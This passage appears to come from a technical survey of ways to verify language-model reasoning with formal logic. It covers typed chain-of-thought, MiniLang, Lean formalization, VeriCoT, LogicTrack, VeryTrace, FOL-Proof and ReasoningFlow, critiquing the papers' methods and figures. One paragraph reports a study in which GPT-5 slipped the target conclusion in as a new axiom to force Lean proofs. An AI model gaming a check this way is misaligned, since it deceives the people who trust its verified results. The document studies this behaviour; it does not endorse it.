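### Typed Chain-of-Thought and its baseline

Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, starts from the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as a program that produces data of that type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Assuming P corresponds to naming the function's input, and discharging that assumption corresponds to completing the function.

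The theory therefore has subproofs built in, but Perrier's system uses very little of it. GPT-5 writes a short arithmetic program, and a checker tests whether its operations fit together. One problem asks for the total when a bush has six clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 single ones:

```
v1 = 6   [count]               premise
v2 = 20  [count]               premise
v3 = 67  [count]               premise
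t1 = v1 × v2 = 120  [count]
t2 = t1 + v3 = 187  [count]
answer: 187  [count]
```

The typing rules require numbers as inputs and track units. Addition needs two quantities in the same unit, so a program can't add dollars to a count of objects. Multiplying a count by dollars gives dollars, and dividing by dollars isn't allowed. The checker builds a graph of which values feed into which operations and looks for a path from the premises to the answer.

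Perrier uses two thresholds for a certificate. The relaxed one requires a path to the answer, but only 30% of the steps have to satisfy their rules' preconditions. The strict one raises this to 80%, requires consistent units in 80% of the operations, and tests whether the numbers agree. A Fitch checker would require every step to be valid, which neither threshold does.

A perfect score wouldn't show that the program solves the problem. If the model had added 6, 20 and 67 to get 93, every input would be a number, every unit would be a count, and the answer would have a path from the premises, so the program would receive a strict certificate even though the answer is wrong. The types rule out some meaningless steps, but they don't test whether the problem calls for addition or multiplication.

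The strict rule can also reject good reasoning. In another example, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The program labels the 60 as a count instead of dollars, but still reaches the right total of $940. The subtraction was correct and the mistake was in the label, but Perrier presents the rejection as catching an invalid operation.

Perrier tested the system on 199 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, with three attempts at each. The system took the most common answer among the certified attempts and gave no answer if none passed. It scored 69.8% with the relaxed threshold and 54.3% with the strict one, while a baseline where GPT-5 gave only an answer scored 19.6%.

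That baseline is not a fair test of the typing because the model writes out its working only in the typed version. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of working through a problem with the effect of checking the work. A better baseline would let GPT-5 reason in ordinary prose and take the most common of three answers. The project's code notebook lists baselines of this kind, but the reported results don't include them.

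Judging by the paper's own counts, checking probably explains only a small part of the gap. Programs that failed the relaxed check still had the right answer 40.9% of the time, about twice the baseline's score. Accepted and rejected programs together were right 63.5% of the time. The baseline score is also surprisingly low for GPT-5 on school arithmetic. Perrier mentions that the model's output was often cut off. If this happened to the baseline too, some of its failures may not have been reasoning errors.

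The certificates did separate better programs from worse ones. Accepted programs were right 87.2% of the time under the relaxed threshold and 91.6% under the strict one, compared with 40.9% and 42.4% for rejected programs. This is the more useful result, but the numbers seem inconsistent. Three attempts at 199 problems should produce 597 programs, but the counts add up to 1,200. Perrier also reports only 35.7% accuracy when all programs vote, which is hard to reconcile with 63.5% of the programs being right.

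The system's rules include "Assume", which turns a statement into a hypothesis, but no rule for discharging one. In practice, the programs contain only arithmetic, so they are also flat lists of steps. Supporting Perrier's further claim that a certificate is evidence of faithfulness would require experiments on how the model reached its answer.

### MiniLang, a simpler language with blocks

None of these systems tests whether subproofs help or hinder a model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *IsaMini*. They designed MiniLang, a reduced version of Isabelle's proof language Isar, and trained models to write both. Both languages can open and discharge assumptions, so the experiment compares a simple block language with a richer one.

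Isar imitates the way mathematicians write, using words such as "this", "then" and "hence" to refer to earlier facts. What these words refer to depends on the surrounding text. "Also … finally" works differently from "moreover … ultimately", although the two mean nearly the same in English. Isar also offers several ways to write the same proof. Xu and colleagues suspected that all this made the language harder for models to learn.

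MiniLang has 16 commands, five of which form its core. HAVE states an intermediate result and opens a block for its proof. INTRO moves the "if" part of a goal into the block as an assumption. CONSIDER introduces a named object or splits a proof into cases. END closes a block, and NEXT closes one and moves on to its neighbour. With Hobbes's two premises named h1 and h2, the conditional could look like this as a step in a larger proof:

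```
HAVE s: "P ⟶ R"
  INTRO
  HAVE q: "Q" END WITH h1
END WITH h2 q
```

INTRO assumes P, which leaves R to prove. The last END proves R and closes the outer block. As in a Fitch proof, later steps can use s but not P or q.

MiniLang's citations are much weaker than Fitch's. END calls Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that looks for useful earlier results and passes the goal to automatic provers. The names after WITH are only hints, so Sledgehammer may ignore them or use other facts, and MiniLang skips any name that doesn't exist. The text therefore shows which assumptions were available at a step, but not which ones the step needed.

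No one had written proofs in MiniLang, so Xu and colleagues built a program that translated about 85% of a large archive of Isar proofs into it. They then fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models and tested them on 2,962 theorems from the archive left out of the fine-tuning data. Because MiniLang comes with an improved version of Sledgehammer, they also trained models for both languages with and without it. The table gives the share of theorems proved in one attempt.

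| Language | DeepSeek-Prover-Base v1.5 | Llemma |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLang with Sledgehammer | 69.1% | 68.0% |
| Isar with Sledgehammer | 63.9% | 63.3% |
| Isar without it | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| MiniLang without it | 35.5% | 35.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 29 percentage points is the difference between the first and third rows. For both models, about 24 or 25 of those points come from Sledgehammer and only about five from the language. About one of the five comes from fewer syntax errors, and the rest mainly from proof steps succeeding more often.

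Without Sledgehammer, models scored three to five points lower in MiniLang, the simpler language, than in Isar. In Isar, a model can finish with one powerful tactic that clears every remaining goal. MiniLang applies each tactic to one goal at a time, so the model has to keep track of how many goals are left. Models often lost count, and 37% of MiniLang's failures in this setting were proofs that stopped too early.

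A simpler block language therefore seems to help modestly if an automatic prover handles the details. The experiment doesn't measure how well the models used subproofs. Nearly 43% of the proofs in the archive are so easy for Sledgehammer that the MiniLang version is a single END, and the test theorems came from the same archive. Results on theorems that need nested assumptions would be more informative.

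### Lean proofs at scale

By late 2026, Lean, which has real scopes for assumptions, was the main system in which programs checked AI reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

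Formalizing a research paper used to take far too long to be practical. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) starts from an old rule of thumb that a page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours to formalize. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, which is a guess, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations would have needed 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI verified it in Lean in 17 hours. That figure is elapsed time, not one person's labour, but the saving is very large under any reasonable assumption. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that mathematicians can follow to verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model.

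Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that never states the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI presented the files only as code that went with the papers and never claimed that they all proved the main theorems.

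Where the code states a main theorem, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. They wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. A month later, Xena reported that no one had systematically run the tests it recommends for AI-written code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

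The Lean code may also come late in the process. For an earlier set of ten problems, OpenAI's model first found the arguments, and people then used it to turn them into manuscripts. The model formalized each one only after that, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In such a case, the checked proof is a second version of an argument already written in prose.

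AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom, writes the formal proof first. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that the system translates the problem into Lean and develops the proof there, while a separate checker tests every step. Mathematicians write the explanation afterwards, so the checked proof is the original, and any mismatch between the two would come from their explanation.

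## Systems that translate ordinary written reasoning into logic

A Lean proof or a list of step records like those of Chen and colleagues can be checked only because a model wrote it for a checker. Other researchers leave the explanation in ordinary language and have a language model translate each step into a formula, which a solver then tests. This can work on explanations that were not written for a checker, but an error in the translation can make the verdict wrong.

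### VeriCoT

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system that goes through an explanation step by step and keeps a growing set of accepted formulas. Their main example asks whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023, under a rule that covers children under 21 who live with a parent. The explanation has four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
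2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.
3. A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Therefore Charlie qualifies.

VeriCoT puts each step through up to four stages.

- **Translation.** A language model writes the step as a formula, reusing names from earlier steps. If it has no name for something, such as a person's age, it adds one and tries again, up to three times. A step in a tax-law example failed here because it contained the word "might", which the target language can't express.
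- **Contradiction test.** The solver Z3 checks whether the accepted formulas imply that the step is false. If they do, VeriCoT records an error and leaves the step out.
- **Entailment test.** If the accepted formulas imply the step, it joins them.
- **Missing premises.** Otherwise, the language model looks for premises in the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that contradict the accepted formulas and tests whether the rest are enough to imply the step. If they aren't, it marks the step "ungrounded".

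Step 2 doesn't follow from Charlie's birth year alone, so it reaches the last stage. The model then adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and the step passes. An explanation is valid only if every step passes.

In step 2, "at most 15" would be consistent with the added premise, because someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so the paper is wrong to call it a contradiction. The claim doesn't follow, so the correct label is "ungrounded". The step fails either way, but VeriCoT also sends its labels back to the model as feedback, and a wrong label could mislead it.

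The method depends on supplying premises. When Feng and colleagues turned that stage off, the share of explanations that passed on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles about simple facts and rules, fell from 45% to 3%. The stage is also a weak point. The premise supplied for step 1 is identical to the step, so the entailment test can't fail. Whether the step is justified therefore depends on whether the question really contains that premise, which VeriCoT leaves to an optional check by a language model.

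In the main test of VeriCoT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the explanations and translated them into logic. On ProofWriter, 94% of the explanations that passed VeriCoT's check had the right answer, compared with 76% of all explanations, so a pass is a useful sign that the answer is right. But VeriCoT rejected about 44% of the explanations that reached the right answer, and the test doesn't show how many of those contained a mistake.

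Feng and colleagues then gave Claude the error reports and asked it to revise. On ProofWriter, the verification pass rate for its explanations rose to 60%, while the accuracy of its answers fell slightly, from 76% to 74%.

One revised explanation, from a biomedical dataset, shows how a conflict can remain after revision. The question was whether certain channels in cell membranes could deliver drugs. The first version failed because it included the claim that these channels carry large molecules after an earlier formula had limited them to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. The revised version passed, but its formulas still include the limit, along with the claims that one type of these channels carries large molecules and that large molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons. Together with the final step, these formulas can all be true only if no large molecules exist. Z3 finds no contradiction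 because no formula requires large molecules to exist.

### A supposition among the accepted statements

VeriCoT has no label for a step that the writer only supposes. Such steps are common. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counts 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 patterns of searching through cases in a collection of model traces.

```
1 | A → B        premise
2 | ¬B           premise
  |-------
3 |  | A         assumption
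  |  |----
4 |  | B         modus ponens, 1, 3
5 |  | ⊥         contradiction, 2, 4
6 | ¬A           proof by contradiction, 3–5
```

If a program keeps one list of accepted statements, starting with the two premises, and tests the list for consistency, it will report an error when the writer supposes A, because the premises imply ¬A. The first step of the argument therefore fails the test, even though the argument is sound.

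If the program adds A anyway, the list becomes inconsistent, and every formula follows from it. An entailment test would then accept any later conclusion, including both C and not C, and a contradiction test would reject them all, so the verdict depends only on which test the program runs first.

VeriCoT starts with an empty set and adds premises when a step needs them, so it goes wrong in a different way. Suppose that the explanation reads "Suppose A. Then B. But not B. So not A", and that the translator writes the first sentence simply as A. Under the procedure printed in the paper, the check goes like this:

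| Step | Accepted before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | ungrounded, but A joins the set |
| B | A | passes, with A → B supplied from the problem |
| ¬B | A, A → B, B | contradiction |
| ¬A | A, A → B, B | contradiction |

VeriCoT rejects ¬B, which the problem gives as a premise, and ¬A, which is the correct conclusion. It keeps A, which is false whenever the premises are true. This happens because the published procedure adds an ungrounded step to the set even after recording the error. If the software leaves such steps out, ¬B and ¬A both pass, but A and B still count as errors, so the explanation fails in either case.

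### LogicTrack

VeriCoT checks a finished explanation, whereas *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes it, so that it can correct a mistake before later steps build on it. The model writes each step in ordinary sentences under three headings: the premises and earlier conclusions that the step uses, any background knowledge such as "a father is a parent", and one new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates all three parts into logic, and Z3 tests whether the first two imply the third. Accepted conclusions join a list that later steps can use.

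Each step gets a score:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the statements the step uses can all be true together and each comes from the problem or is acceptable common sense, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the statements imply its opposite or the translation is malformed. If the solver reaches neither result, the step gets partial credit. A step needs a score of at least 0.8, and the average over all steps so far must be at least 0.5. When a step falls short, the model receives a short error report and tries again.

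Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight datasets. These are some of the results on ProofWriter:

| Model | Right answers, without → with LogicTrack | Unverified steps, without → with LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% → 80% | 37% → 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% → 39% | 38% → 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 57% | 41% → 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 88% → 86% | 65% → 37% |
| GPT-5-nano | 100% → 99.5% | 25% → 21% |

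With LogicTrack, more steps passed the check for every model, but only two of the five gave noticeably more right answers. GPT-5-nano answered every question correctly without LogicTrack, yet a quarter of its steps failed the check. Many of those failures probably came from the translation or from loosely worded steps. The same translator and solver both guided the models and measured the result, so some of the improvement may come from wording that GPT-4o-mini translates more easily.

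LogicTrack discourages suppositions by prompting the model never to fill logical gaps with assumptions or speculate about other facts. In the example above, the model can skip "suppose A" and conclude ¬A directly from A → B and ¬B, which Z3 accepts as one step. In a longer proof by contradiction, the model would have to either give the solver a much bigger step to check or repeat "if A" in every intermediate conclusion.

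If the model supposes A and cites the two premises, Z3 finds that they imply not-A, and the step scores zero for verification. But after two failed attempts at a step, LogicTrack accepts the higher-scoring one so that the explanation can continue. A could then enter the list as an ordinary conclusion. With a further premise A → C, a later step could cite A and conclude C. C would pass because Z3 would test only the statements cited in that step, and A and A → C are consistent. A Fitch checker would catch this use of an assumption outside its subproof.

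### VeryTrace

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, translate a finished explanation into a small programming language. A language model first extracts the facts, standing assumptions, constraints and goal from the problem. The explanation isn't part of its input at this stage, which prevents it from inventing facts to justify a mistake. A second call translates the explanation into four types of step:

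- COMPUTE assigns a value to a variable, such as x = 2 × 15, and a program repeats the calculation.
- DEDUCE draws a conclusion by a named rule. The rules are modus ponens, joining two statements with "and", chaining equalities, and a catch-all called "direct". A language model judges whether the conclusion follows.
- ASSUME cites something from the context of the problem.
- CONCLUDE gives the final answer.

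A program also checks that each step cites only earlier steps and, where it can, that the constraints hold throughout. The original model then gets a list of errors and revises its explanation, for up to five rounds.

With this feedback, a reasoning version of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B solved 27 of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, up from 25. It improved from 60% to 89% on planning routes for a robot. Llama 3.3 70B went from solving one AIME problem to solving eight, but the reasoning version of Qwen did the translating and judging in that test too. Because the feedback came from a much stronger model, Llama's gain doesn't isolate the effect of the format. When Zhong and colleagues tested the verifier separately on school arithmetic, it accepted about 10% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11% of the correct ones.

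An ASSUME step refers to the standing assumptions, which hold at every step, rather than opening a subproof, and the language has no way to discharge an assumption. The translation prompt tells the model to add any further assumptions it finds in the explanation to the standing list, so "Suppose A" would probably end up there, available to every later step. This also weakens the protection of the first stage, since an explanation can again introduce its own convenient facts. The model that judges DEDUCE steps might detect the problem, but the format gives it no rule to apply. Zhong and colleagues name case analysis and induction as future additions.

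### What subproofs would change

Automated provers already have the missing mechanism. *Generative Logic* (2025) describes one that puts the consequences of each extra assumption in an inner scope, which works like a Fitch subproof. When the prover reaches the goal of an inner scope, it moves the result to the outer scope without the assumption and deletes everything else in the inner scope.

VeriCoT could handle the example in the same way. "Suppose A" would open an inner set of statements, the contradiction between B and ¬B would complete it, and only ¬A would join the outer set. A contradiction would be the intended result inside the subproof but still an error in the outer set. This would need little new software, because SMT-LIB, the language into which VeriCoT and LogicTrack translate, has push and pop commands for adding formulas temporarily.

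Subproofs would not correct a mistranslated formula. If the translator writes B → A where the problem states A → B, a program can track every assumption correctly and still check an argument about a different problem.

### How often translations are wrong

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested three small open models from 2024 on translating English sentences into formulas. On three established datasets of simple sentences, between 66% and 74% of the formulas matched the reference. On a harder set that Clark and Katz built from longer sentences, 692 of 3,000 matched, or 23%. Another 1,288 were malformed, which a program can detect easily. The remaining formulas, about 1,000, were well-formed, so a solver would accept them even though they differ from the reference.

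Larger models do better, but a formula that passes the software's checks can still be wrong. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent translated mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87% of the translations, but only 58% had the right meaning. The newest models in the study may make few such mistakes. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two models released after it, and a review classified only four as translation errors.

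Error rates are also hard to measure accurately because the reference formulas contain mistakes. When *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrected two widely used datasets, the measured accuracy of three models rose by 11 to 23 points. Earlier estimates of GPT-4's accuracy ranged from about 52% on one dataset to about 80% on the other, according to *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025).

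A model that writes both the formulas and the proof could also distort the formulas to make the proof work. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems in Lean. When a model wrote the formulas and the proof in one pass, the paper found no systematic sign of such distortion, and the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

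The results changed when the researchers had each model finalize its translation before proving the conclusion. GPT-5 added new axioms at the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of those runs the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can catch this by comparing the translations from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation, and its mistakes were in the original formulas. In one single-pass run, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The proof was valid, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the change in meaning.

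### Detecting a wrong translation

The simplest way to check a translation is to show another model the sentence and the formula and ask whether they match. On Clark and Katz's harder sentences, their best judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 99% of the correct formulas but rejected only half of the wrong ones. They also tried translating each formula into English and back into logic, then testing whether the result was equivalent to the original. That method rejected nearly all the formulas, including 99% of the correct ones.

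Stronger language models are more useful as judges of translations. In *Beyond Compilation*, model judgments agreed with human ones 91.5% of the time. But *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), which had Lean experts check translations by hand, concluded that published accuracy figures were largely inflated because language models had done the grading.

FOL-Proof reaches its verdict without using a language model. A hand-built English grammar produces the possible readings of a sentence, a program converts them into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read a book, possibly different ones, or that they all read the same one. FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either reading. It rejects a formula only after ruling out every reading it can convert, and gives no verdict if the search is incomplete.

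Clark and Katz made nearly 50,000 wrong formulas, each by changing one thing in a correct formula, such as reversing an implication or dropping a condition. FOL-Proof rejected them all. On translations that the three models had produced, it agreed with the reference at least 99.7% of the time. These figures apply to a narrow kind of English. Each dataset has its own conventions, and the researchers wrote separate conversion rules for each one with a language model's help. They tested each set of rules partly on cases from the same dataset.

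The method also leaves many questions unanswered. Clark and Katz passed a problem to a solver only if FOL-Proof had certified every premise and the question. All of the system's answers were then correct, but it answered only 26% of the ProofWriter questions, 57% of those in a second dataset and 70% in a third. When it used the first well-formed translation without any check, it answered 77% of the ProofWriter questions correctly but got many others wrong.

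A certificate means that a formula matches a possible reading of the sentence, which may not be the intended one. FOL-Proof accepted a few formulas that disagreed with the reference translation, including some that translated sentences like "some student did not pass" as "no student passed". The grammar allows that reading, although English speakers rarely mean it.

FOL-Proof also works on one sentence at a time, while the scope of a supposition depends on the surrounding text. It could certify the formula for "n is odd" without determining whether the writer asserts this or only supposes it. The end of a supposition is even harder to identify, because writers often don't mark it. A translator that produced Fitch proofs from prose would have to choose where each subproof closes. Closing one too late would let the checker accept a step that wrongly relies on the assumption, while closing it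 too early would make the checker reject a sound argument.

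## What free-form reasoning contains that a Fitch proof cannot hold

Free-form reasoning contains sentences that aren't steps in an argument, and even a perfect translator into Fitch format would have to decide what to do with them. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) divided 13 reasoning traces into 2,030 sentences and found a checkable claim in only 1,171 of them. The other 42% included plans ("Let us consider this approach") and comments on progress ("This seems reasonable").

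### The parts of a reasoning trace

*ReasoningFlow* offers a finer breakdown, dividing traces into steps, mostly single sentences, then giving each step a type and labelling the links between steps. It covers 31 traces annotated by hand (about 2,100 steps) and another 1,260 annotated by language models (about 248,000 steps). The 1,260 came from three models that reason at length (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two that don't (Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3). All five models are now more than a year old.

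The scheme divides the steps a model writes into eight types. The last column of this table is an assessment of where each type would go in a Fitch proof.

| Type | What it does | Place in a Fitch proof |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | announces what to do next | none |
| Fact | recalls a law, definition or constant | a premise, if the auditor allows it |
| Reasoning | derives something from earlier steps | a line with a rule and citations |
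| Restatement | repeats the problem or an earlier step | a repetition |
| Assumption | supposes something that may be false | the first line of a subproof |
| Example | tries a particular instance | a line, if it follows from a general statement |
| Reflection | expresses doubt, approval or confusion | none |
| Conclusion | gives an intermediate or final answer | a line, often the last |

There are also 14 types of link. The "infer" link joins a result to the steps that support it, much like a Fitch citation. Most of the others have no Fitch equivalent. For example, "verify" joins a step to a plan to check it, "backtrack" joins a plan to its replacement, and "uncertain" joins a step to a later expression of doubt. The links describe how the text reads, which isn't the same as how one step influenced another inside the model.

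Two people independently annotated each of the 31 traces and agreed closely, scoring 0.89 for step types and 0.92 for links on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The language models did less well. Measured against the human annotations, the best scored 0.87 for step types but only 0.65 for links, on a measure that penalises both missed and spurious labels. The model that was better at annotating links failed repeatedly on 289 of the 1,260 traces, so a weaker model annotated those. Any count that depends on links is therefore approximate.

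### Assumptions that nobody discharges

Assumptions make up only 2.8% of the steps, or roughly 7,000. The researchers based this step type on the subproofs of natural deduction and looked for two patterns in how models use it. They found 161 proofs by contradiction, where a later step contradicts the assumption, and 2,514 case searches, where one assumption leads to another, as when a model tries an even number and then an odd one. Together these patterns cover 41.9% of the assumptions.

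A model can match a pattern without completing a valid argument. For example, a model that tried 4 and 6 but skipped 5 would still match the second pattern.

*ReasoningFlow* doesn't break down the remaining 58% (about 4,000 assumptions), but its annotation guide suggests what some of them are. One example in the guide assumes a value of around 3,000 for a property of methane. If the model uses this value and never returns to it, the assumption is still open when the model gives its answer. Others may be single suppositions that the model followed to a result, as in the proof of a conditional, or suppositions that it dropped. The automatic annotator may also have missed links that would place some of them in the two patterns.

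Uncertain facts are probably common, since 990 of the 1,260 traces answer science questions and only 150 answer mathematics ones. Fitch's format would help here by forcing the writer either to list the value as a premise, where a reader could question it, or to discharge it and conclude only that the answer follows if the value is 3,000. A writer using prose can easily do neither. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues describe a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 recalled a baseball statistic with words such as "I'm not sure", then treated it as established a few steps later without new evidence.

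None of the 14 link types marks the discharge of an assumption. A program could follow the "infer" links to find which steps depend on an assumption, as it can in a Lemmon proof, but it would have to guess where the model discharged it.

### Errors that never reach the answer

A language model also judged whether each reasoning step was correct. In the three models that reason at length, 79.6% of the faulty steps never connected to the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% to a right one. The paper's counts for each model give slightly different shares of 83%, 11% and 6%. Nearly all these errors come from science questions, but the 399 from competition mathematics split almost the same way.

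The judge was not very precise. When the researchers checked 153 of the errors it had flagged, they agreed clearly with 61%, partly with 19% and not at all with 20%. The finding that most errors go unused is more reliable. With a different annotator, the unused share for DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics rose only from 89.3% to 89.7%, although the split between the other two groups changed a lot.

In a further check of 30 errors marked as unused, twelve belonged to a strategy that the model abandoned, and the model corrected another ten. Three depended on an assumption that it later rejected, and two concerned irrelevant facts. The annotator had missed links between the last three and the answer.

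Of these, only the three under a rejected assumption fit naturally in a Fitch proof. A subproof can contain false statements, as long as they follow from its assumption and the lines it may cite. The abandoned strategies and corrected slips are harder to fit, and they make up most of the sample. A checker that rejected a whole trace for one bad step would reject many traces whose final argument was sound.

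### Converting a trace line by line

A small invented example shows what happens in a conversion. The question is whether Ann is coming to a party. If Ann comes, Ben comes. If Ben comes, Cara doesn't. If Cara comes, Ann comes. At least one of Ann and Cara comes. A model's trace might read:

```
a  I'll look for a guest whose presence leads to a contradiction.
b  Ann probably comes.
c  Suppose Ben comes.
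d  Then Ann comes too.
e  Wait, the rule goes from Ann to Ben, not from Ben to Ann.
f  I'll try Cara. Suppose Cara comes.
g  Then Ann comes, so Ben comes, so Cara doesn't come.
h  That's a contradiction, so Cara doesn't come.
i  So Ann comes.
```

With A, B and C for "Ann comes", "Ben comes" and "Cara comes", the closest Fitch version is:

```
 1 | A → B        premise
 2 | B → ¬C       premise
 3 | C → A        premise
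 4 | A ∨ C        premise
   |-------
 5 |  | B         assumption
   |  |----
 6 |  | A         modus ponens, 1, 5   (wrong)
   |
 7 |  | C         assumption
   |  |----
 8 |  | A         modus ponens, 3, 7
 9 |  | B         modus ponens, 1, 8
10 |  | ¬C        modus ponens, 2, 9
11 |  | ⊥         contradiction, 7, 10
12 | ¬C           proof by contradiction, 7–11
13 | A            other case ruled out, 4, 12
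```

| Sentence | What it is | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| a | plan | nowhere |
| b | guess | nowhere |
| c | assumption | line 5 |
| d | faulty inference | line 6, which fails |
| e | doubt and correction | nowhere, though line 1 already states the rule |
| f | change of plan, then an assumption | the second half becomes line 7 |
| g | three inferences | lines 8–10 |
| h | contradiction and discharge | lines 11 and 12 |
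| i | answer | line 13 |

A strict checker rejects this proof at line 6, because A doesn't follow from A → B and B. No later line cites line 6, but the checker tests every line, including those in abandoned branches. If the converter deletes line 6, the proof passes. Line 5 can stay as a one-line subproof, since the rules don't require later lines to cite a subproof.

The converter could also keep A on line 6 by marking it as a second assumption inside the first. That version also passes, but it misreports the trace, because the model incorrectly inferred that Ann comes rather than assuming it.

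Sentence e is the hardest to place because no Fitch rule retracts an inference; closing a subproof only discharges its assumption. The problem would be worse if the model had written "Ben comes" as a plain claim and then withdrawn it, because that line would be at the outer level and remain accessible to the end of the proof unless the converter removed it. Such corrections are routine. In *ReasoningFlow*, the models that reason at length checked or corrected an intermediate step about 19 times per trace, and Hu and colleagues show a small fine-tuned model dropping a non sequitur and then completing the correct deduction.

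Leaving out the plan in sentence (a) does little harm, but doubts can be informative. In *ReasoningFlow*, a step was correct 78% of the time when the model followed it with approval, 66% when it followed it with uncertainty, and 46% when it followed it with a negative comment. The pattern was weaker but still held with a different annotator. A person could use those doubts to decide which parts of a trace to read closely, but the Fitch version leaves them out.

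### Thinking aloud in the comments

Many formal languages allow such remarks in comments, which the checker ignores. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that some models used the comments in their NDL proofs as scratch paper. In one proof, Mistral's Magistral assumed B and then ¬C, and wrote a step that derived a contradiction from C and ¬C. It added the comment "But C is not directly available here" next to the step. Magistral left the bad step in place and discussed other approaches, ending with the remark that this was probably a dead end.

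Some models wrote comments such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Let me restart with a clearer strategy" in their proofs. Magistral did this most, but more than 10% of Claude Opus 4's proofs also contained such comments. GPT-4.1 wrote them too, and Grok 4 did occasionally. The Gemini models, OpenAI's o-series, and GPT-5 and its successors did not.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this a failure of cognitive control, because the models didn't separate their search from the finished product. That seems a little harsh for GPT-4.1, which has no hidden reasoning and so could only search in its visible output. The description fits Magistral better, since it is a reasoning model.

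Comments can also help a model find a proof. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that writes Lean proofs one action at a time, with hidden reasoning before each action. The model has no access to that reasoning later, so it uses comments to carry ideas forward. Its developers had to require comments early in training, but later the reward for successful proofs was enough to keep the model writing them. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) found that copying parts of an informal proof into a formal outline as comments helped a model write the outline.

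A converter could therefore keep sentences a, b and e as comments beside the proof. The comments would not affect the checker's verdict, but they would put unchecked text next to checked text. A valid line can have a comment that gives a wrong reason for it, and a hurried reader may assume that the checker verified both.

### Steps that "clearly follow"

The invented trace spells out its main argument, but in many traces the model would just write "Clearly Cara can't come", a conclusion that takes lines 7 to 12 of the Fitch version to prove. A reader can't tell from the word "clearly" whether the model had worked out those steps or was guessing.

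Even strong models have difficulty judging such gaps in prose. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 proofs of university-level mathematics that experts had already marked. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 cases it was too strict, often because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs. Of these, 74 had errors of reasoning, a category that includes unjustified leaps, and 25 had structural faults such as an incomplete argument.

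A Fitch checker allows no gaps, so no one has to judge which gaps are acceptable, but the proofs become much longer. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that checks each step strictly but doesn't require every basic inference. According to the paper, requiring them all would drastically increase the length and make the model perform worse.

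A solver can also check whether a large step follows. This works when the text states everything the step needs, and prose often doesn't. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues translated each step and its stated premises for Z3, so any small leap or unstated assumption made the step fail. Their system, which also checked factual claims separately, caught 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were errors. Mistranslations and the factual check probably caused some of the false alarms, so the 31% figure doesn't measure the effect of skipped steps alone.

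A converter that fills gaps in a model's reasoning may supply steps the model never worked out. Suppose a second model turns "Clearly Cara can't come" into lines 7 to 12 of a Fitch proof. If the checker accepts them, we know that the claim is provable and that the second model could prove it, but not that the first model had an argument. The converter could at least mark every line that has no counterpart in the original text.

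### Searching first and proving afterwards

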